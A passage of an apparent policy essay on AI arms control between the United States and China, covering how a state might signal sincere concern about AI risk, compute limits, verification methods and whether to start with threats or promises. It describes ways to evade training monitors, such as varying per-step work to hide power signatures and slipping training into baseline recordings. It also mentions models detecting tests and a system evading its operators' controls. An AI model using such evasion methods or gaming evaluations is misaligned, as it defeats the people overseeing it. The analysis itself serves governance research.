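
Suppose B sees a 30 per cent chance that A's fear of AI is sincere, and A threatens to sabotage any project that goes past level 5. If sincere and insincere states would make that threat equally often, B's estimate should stay at 30 per cent. Now suppose A also stops its own project at level 5. If a sincere state would do so 80 per cent of the time and an insincere one 10 per cent, B should raise its estimate to about 77 per cent (0.24 divided by 0.31). A's promise to leave a compliant B alone also becomes easier to believe. If only an insincere A would break that promise, and would do so half the time, the chance of attack after complying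 falls from 35 to 11 per cent, further below the 40 per cent at which B defied the line in the earlier example.

All this depends on B being able to verify the halt. An insincere state could announce one and carry on in secret. If it would do that 70 per cent of the time, and really stop 10 per cent of the time, B would hear the announcement equally often from both kinds of state, and its estimate would return to 30 per cent. Inspectors who exposed half of the false halts would raise that estimate to 43 per cent, and exposing nine in ten would raise it to 67 per cent. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how their November pledge on human control of military AI will work, so the pledge has the same weakness.

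A also has to give something up by halting. If A is two years away from level 5, it sacrifices nothing yet by promising to stop there. An insincere state might then make the promise 60 per cent of the time, and B's estimate that A is sincere would rise only to 36 per cent. The signal is strongest when A is already at the threshold and ahead of B. Even then, Karl Mueller warns in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, reputations change slowly, and foreign audiences can almost always find something that fits their suspicions. B might decide, for example, that A stopped because it ran short of chips.

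### Equal limits and inspection

If A fears the danger, it gives up little by accepting an equal limit, because it would have stopped there anyway. But the same limit can affect the two states differently. If A has ten times as many chips as B, a cap on the size of each training run lets A do ten permitted runs for every one of B's, and A would pull ahead faster if the agreement collapsed. B could suspect that A chose the cap to preserve its lead.

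A could reassure B by leaving its own data centres open to attack, so that B could punish it for cheating. Mueller lists deliberate vulnerability among the ways to reassure a rival, but notes that it would be hard for the United States because its AI industry is large, has many duplicate parts and is mostly privately owned.

The two states would also have to agree on a specific limit on training. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for controlling AI by international agreement. Only four specify such a limit, and even those differ by up to a factor of a thousand, from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

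*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspectors' visits to declared data centres as deployable now, though they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The strictest audits, which would include destructive tests on sample chips and constant checks for deception, are not yet feasible.

The main drawback for A is the loss of secrecy. Vaynman and Volpe place AI, whose civilian and military uses overlap, in a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspectors could not check one use without seeing secrets about the other. They suggest that leading states and companies instead agree on standards that make military AI recognisable, such as separate hardware. Such standards could ease a fear of domination but would do little about loss of control, because developers could lose control of a civilian system too.

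Measuring a data centre's power use could reduce the need for inspectors to look inside. Large training runs alternate about once a second between heavy computation and lighter communication, so their power use has a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. With a false-alarm rate of one in a hundred, the software detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that nobody was trying to hide. Of eight ways to hide a run, varying the amount of work in each step was the most effective. It concealed up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but the software still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs over a day. In small-scale training, this method also required 93 to 267 per cent more computation to reach the same result. However, the power data were simulated, and other machinery with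 a similar rhythm can set off the alarm.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a monitor on real hardware, but only on a single chip. A probe recorded the chip's supply current during permitted work, and software then flagged anything different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. But the method depends on the original recordings containing only permitted work. When Kimpson added about a minute and a half of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, the monitor missed every instance of one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. If A made those recordings without close supervision, it could include training in them, and B could end up trusting a monitor that misses hidden training.

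Another approach is to tap every wire that carries information into or out of a data centre, as Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The taps would store a short code for each piece of traffic, and an auditor could later demand the matching data. Neither state would have to trust a processor supplied by the other. Engineers still have to build a demonstration device, which Cankaya and colleagues expect to take a small team a few months.

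*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that governments could test verification methods on export controls first and use them for wider agreements later. This would provide practical experience, but if China first saw inspectors enforcing American chip controls, it might not believe that later inspections were about safety.

### What inspectors could miss

Undeclared sites are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could control the sites they know about, if necessary by having them shut down. Satellites can usually find a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, because it needs conspicuous cooling equipment. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. But Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide a site with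 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

How much this matters depends on the limit. If each chip performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would reach the MIRI draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about three days, but would need about eight years to reach 10^27. The more cautious A is, the lower its limit will be, and the harder it will be for A to prove that it is obeying that limit.

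Research is even harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods, some of which are not ready for use. An earlier study that Scher cites found that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop about half of the new techniques in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small, so inspectors would have to rely more on people. They could reward whistleblowers or station auditors permanently in AI companies, as the United States has done at its nuclear power plants since 1978. They could also demand short-notice inspections that the host country may not refuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for these, but no state has used them.

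Automation would change this work too. AI systems are easier to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, and a project with few human staff would have few potential whistleblowers. But monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people that way.

### Evidence, rewards and outside judges

Inspectors can show B that A has stopped, but not that A was right to stop, so B may accept that A is sincere, conclude that it is mistaken, and go on to level 8. Shared evidence of danger could change B's own threshold. If A showed B's scientists a system that had evaded its operators' controls, and those scientists got the same result with B's own models, B could judge the danger largely without relying on A's motives.

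By sharing its evidence, A would reveal how capable its systems are and perhaps how to build them. B could suspect A of showing only the frightening results. The testing methods are also weak, because models can often detect when they are being tested. A could present the evidence in the US–China dialogue, although Trump was rejecting such cooperation about a week after the September summit, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Mazarr would begin with dangers that both governments already fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. That is easier because neither state has to give up a project it wants.

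A could also reward B for staying below the line. Suppose B doubts that A will attack and values crossing the line at 20. A reward worth more than 20 would be enough if B were sure to receive it, but if B sees only an even chance that A will deliver, the reward has to be worth more than 40. Mueller, who calls this approach "reassure and reward", recommends benefits that continue only while the other side behaves well. If A provides the benefits every year, B can restart its project if they stop, so it risks less by agreeing.

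The most convincing reward might be advanced chips for use below the line, because a state that wanted to contain its rival would be very reluctant to supply them. But B could use the same chips to cross the line, so A would need inspectors to see where they went. Mueller also warns that sharing technology tends to improve a rival's ability to attack. Money, or medicines discovered with AI, would be safer to share and require no new means of verification, though B might see them as a poor substitute for the technology. For now, Mueller thinks reassurance and rewards are more promising with other countries than between the United States and China.

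Finally, A could let somebody else choose the line. A panel of scientists from other countries might set it at level 6 instead of A's preferred level 4. A would then have to tolerate systems it considers too dangerous. But if A would never have attacked below level 6, it would give up nothing it could have enforced alone. B might still distrust panel members whose countries depend on A for trade or protection.

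The IAEA is the usual model for such a body. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the IAEA combines accounts of nuclear material with inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. A panel on AI could borrow most of these methods, but it would have no agreed unit of danger to record in its accounts.

### Whether to start with threats or promises

Hendrycks and Khoja write that states "are not going to rush to implement verification mechanisms without a strong cause", and they expect the threat of sabotage to provide one. In their account, each state first deters the other with its own spies and saboteurs. The two states then accept inspections because they prefer them to an all-out race that each treats as an emergency.

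Abecassis objects that this is circular, because the threat needs the monitoring it is supposed to win. Suppose spies would notice an intelligence recursion in B only 30 per cent of the time, and A would attack whenever it noticed one. With the earlier figures of 100 for B's gain, 150 for the punishment A inflicts and an even chance that the attack succeeds, starting the recursion is worth 40 to B. If inspectors raised the chance of detection to 90 per cent, it would be worth −80. B therefore has good reason to keep inspectors out, and A's threat is too weak to make B admit them.

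A could escape the circularity by threatening to attack if B refuses inspection, but an insincere A would make the same demand to find targets. Abecassis favours an earlier red line, at chip factories and large data centres, which avoids this problem because satellites can find large sites without B's permission. Chip production is also concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that frontier AI chips use, and only one makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. The circularity objection is therefore strong against a first red line at automated research but much weaker against one at large data centres. A could later offer to relax the data-centre line in return for inspections.

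Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, would start with the United States and China formally committing not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare society for AI-related harm through measures such as better cybersecurity and disaster recovery. Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for these commitments alone to be enough. But if superintelligence emerges as gradually as he expects, the dangers will arrive as separate incidents that a well-prepared country can survive.

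If B believed A's promise not to use force, it would have no need to race for protection against A. But B could also go on to level 8 without fear of interference, because A would have given up its means of enforcing a line. If A fears domination, it might accept this, since it would stay close behind B and could still retaliate if B attacked. If A fears loss of control, it would be relying on its defences against a system that B itself could not stop. It would also have to keep investing in AI to avoid falling behind, which would make it hard to halt its own project, the most persuasive signal of sincerity.

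Frelinger and Mueller's "Rideout" strategy also relies on resilience. It aims to avoid strategic disaster on the way to advanced AI, whatever course development takes, and they say it is not meant to restrict the pace of progress. Resilience also makes A's threshold less binding, even if A promises nothing, because better defences in B raise the level of danger at which an attack is worthwhile.

A could keep more of its leverage by promising not to attack as long as both states stayed below level 5 and admitted inspectors. B would get the assurance it needs, and A could still threaten to attack if B broke the terms. But the promise would depend on how well inspectors could detect violations. With the methods available in 2026, A might have to accept a higher limit than it wanted, one that a state could exceed only by using a site too large to hide.
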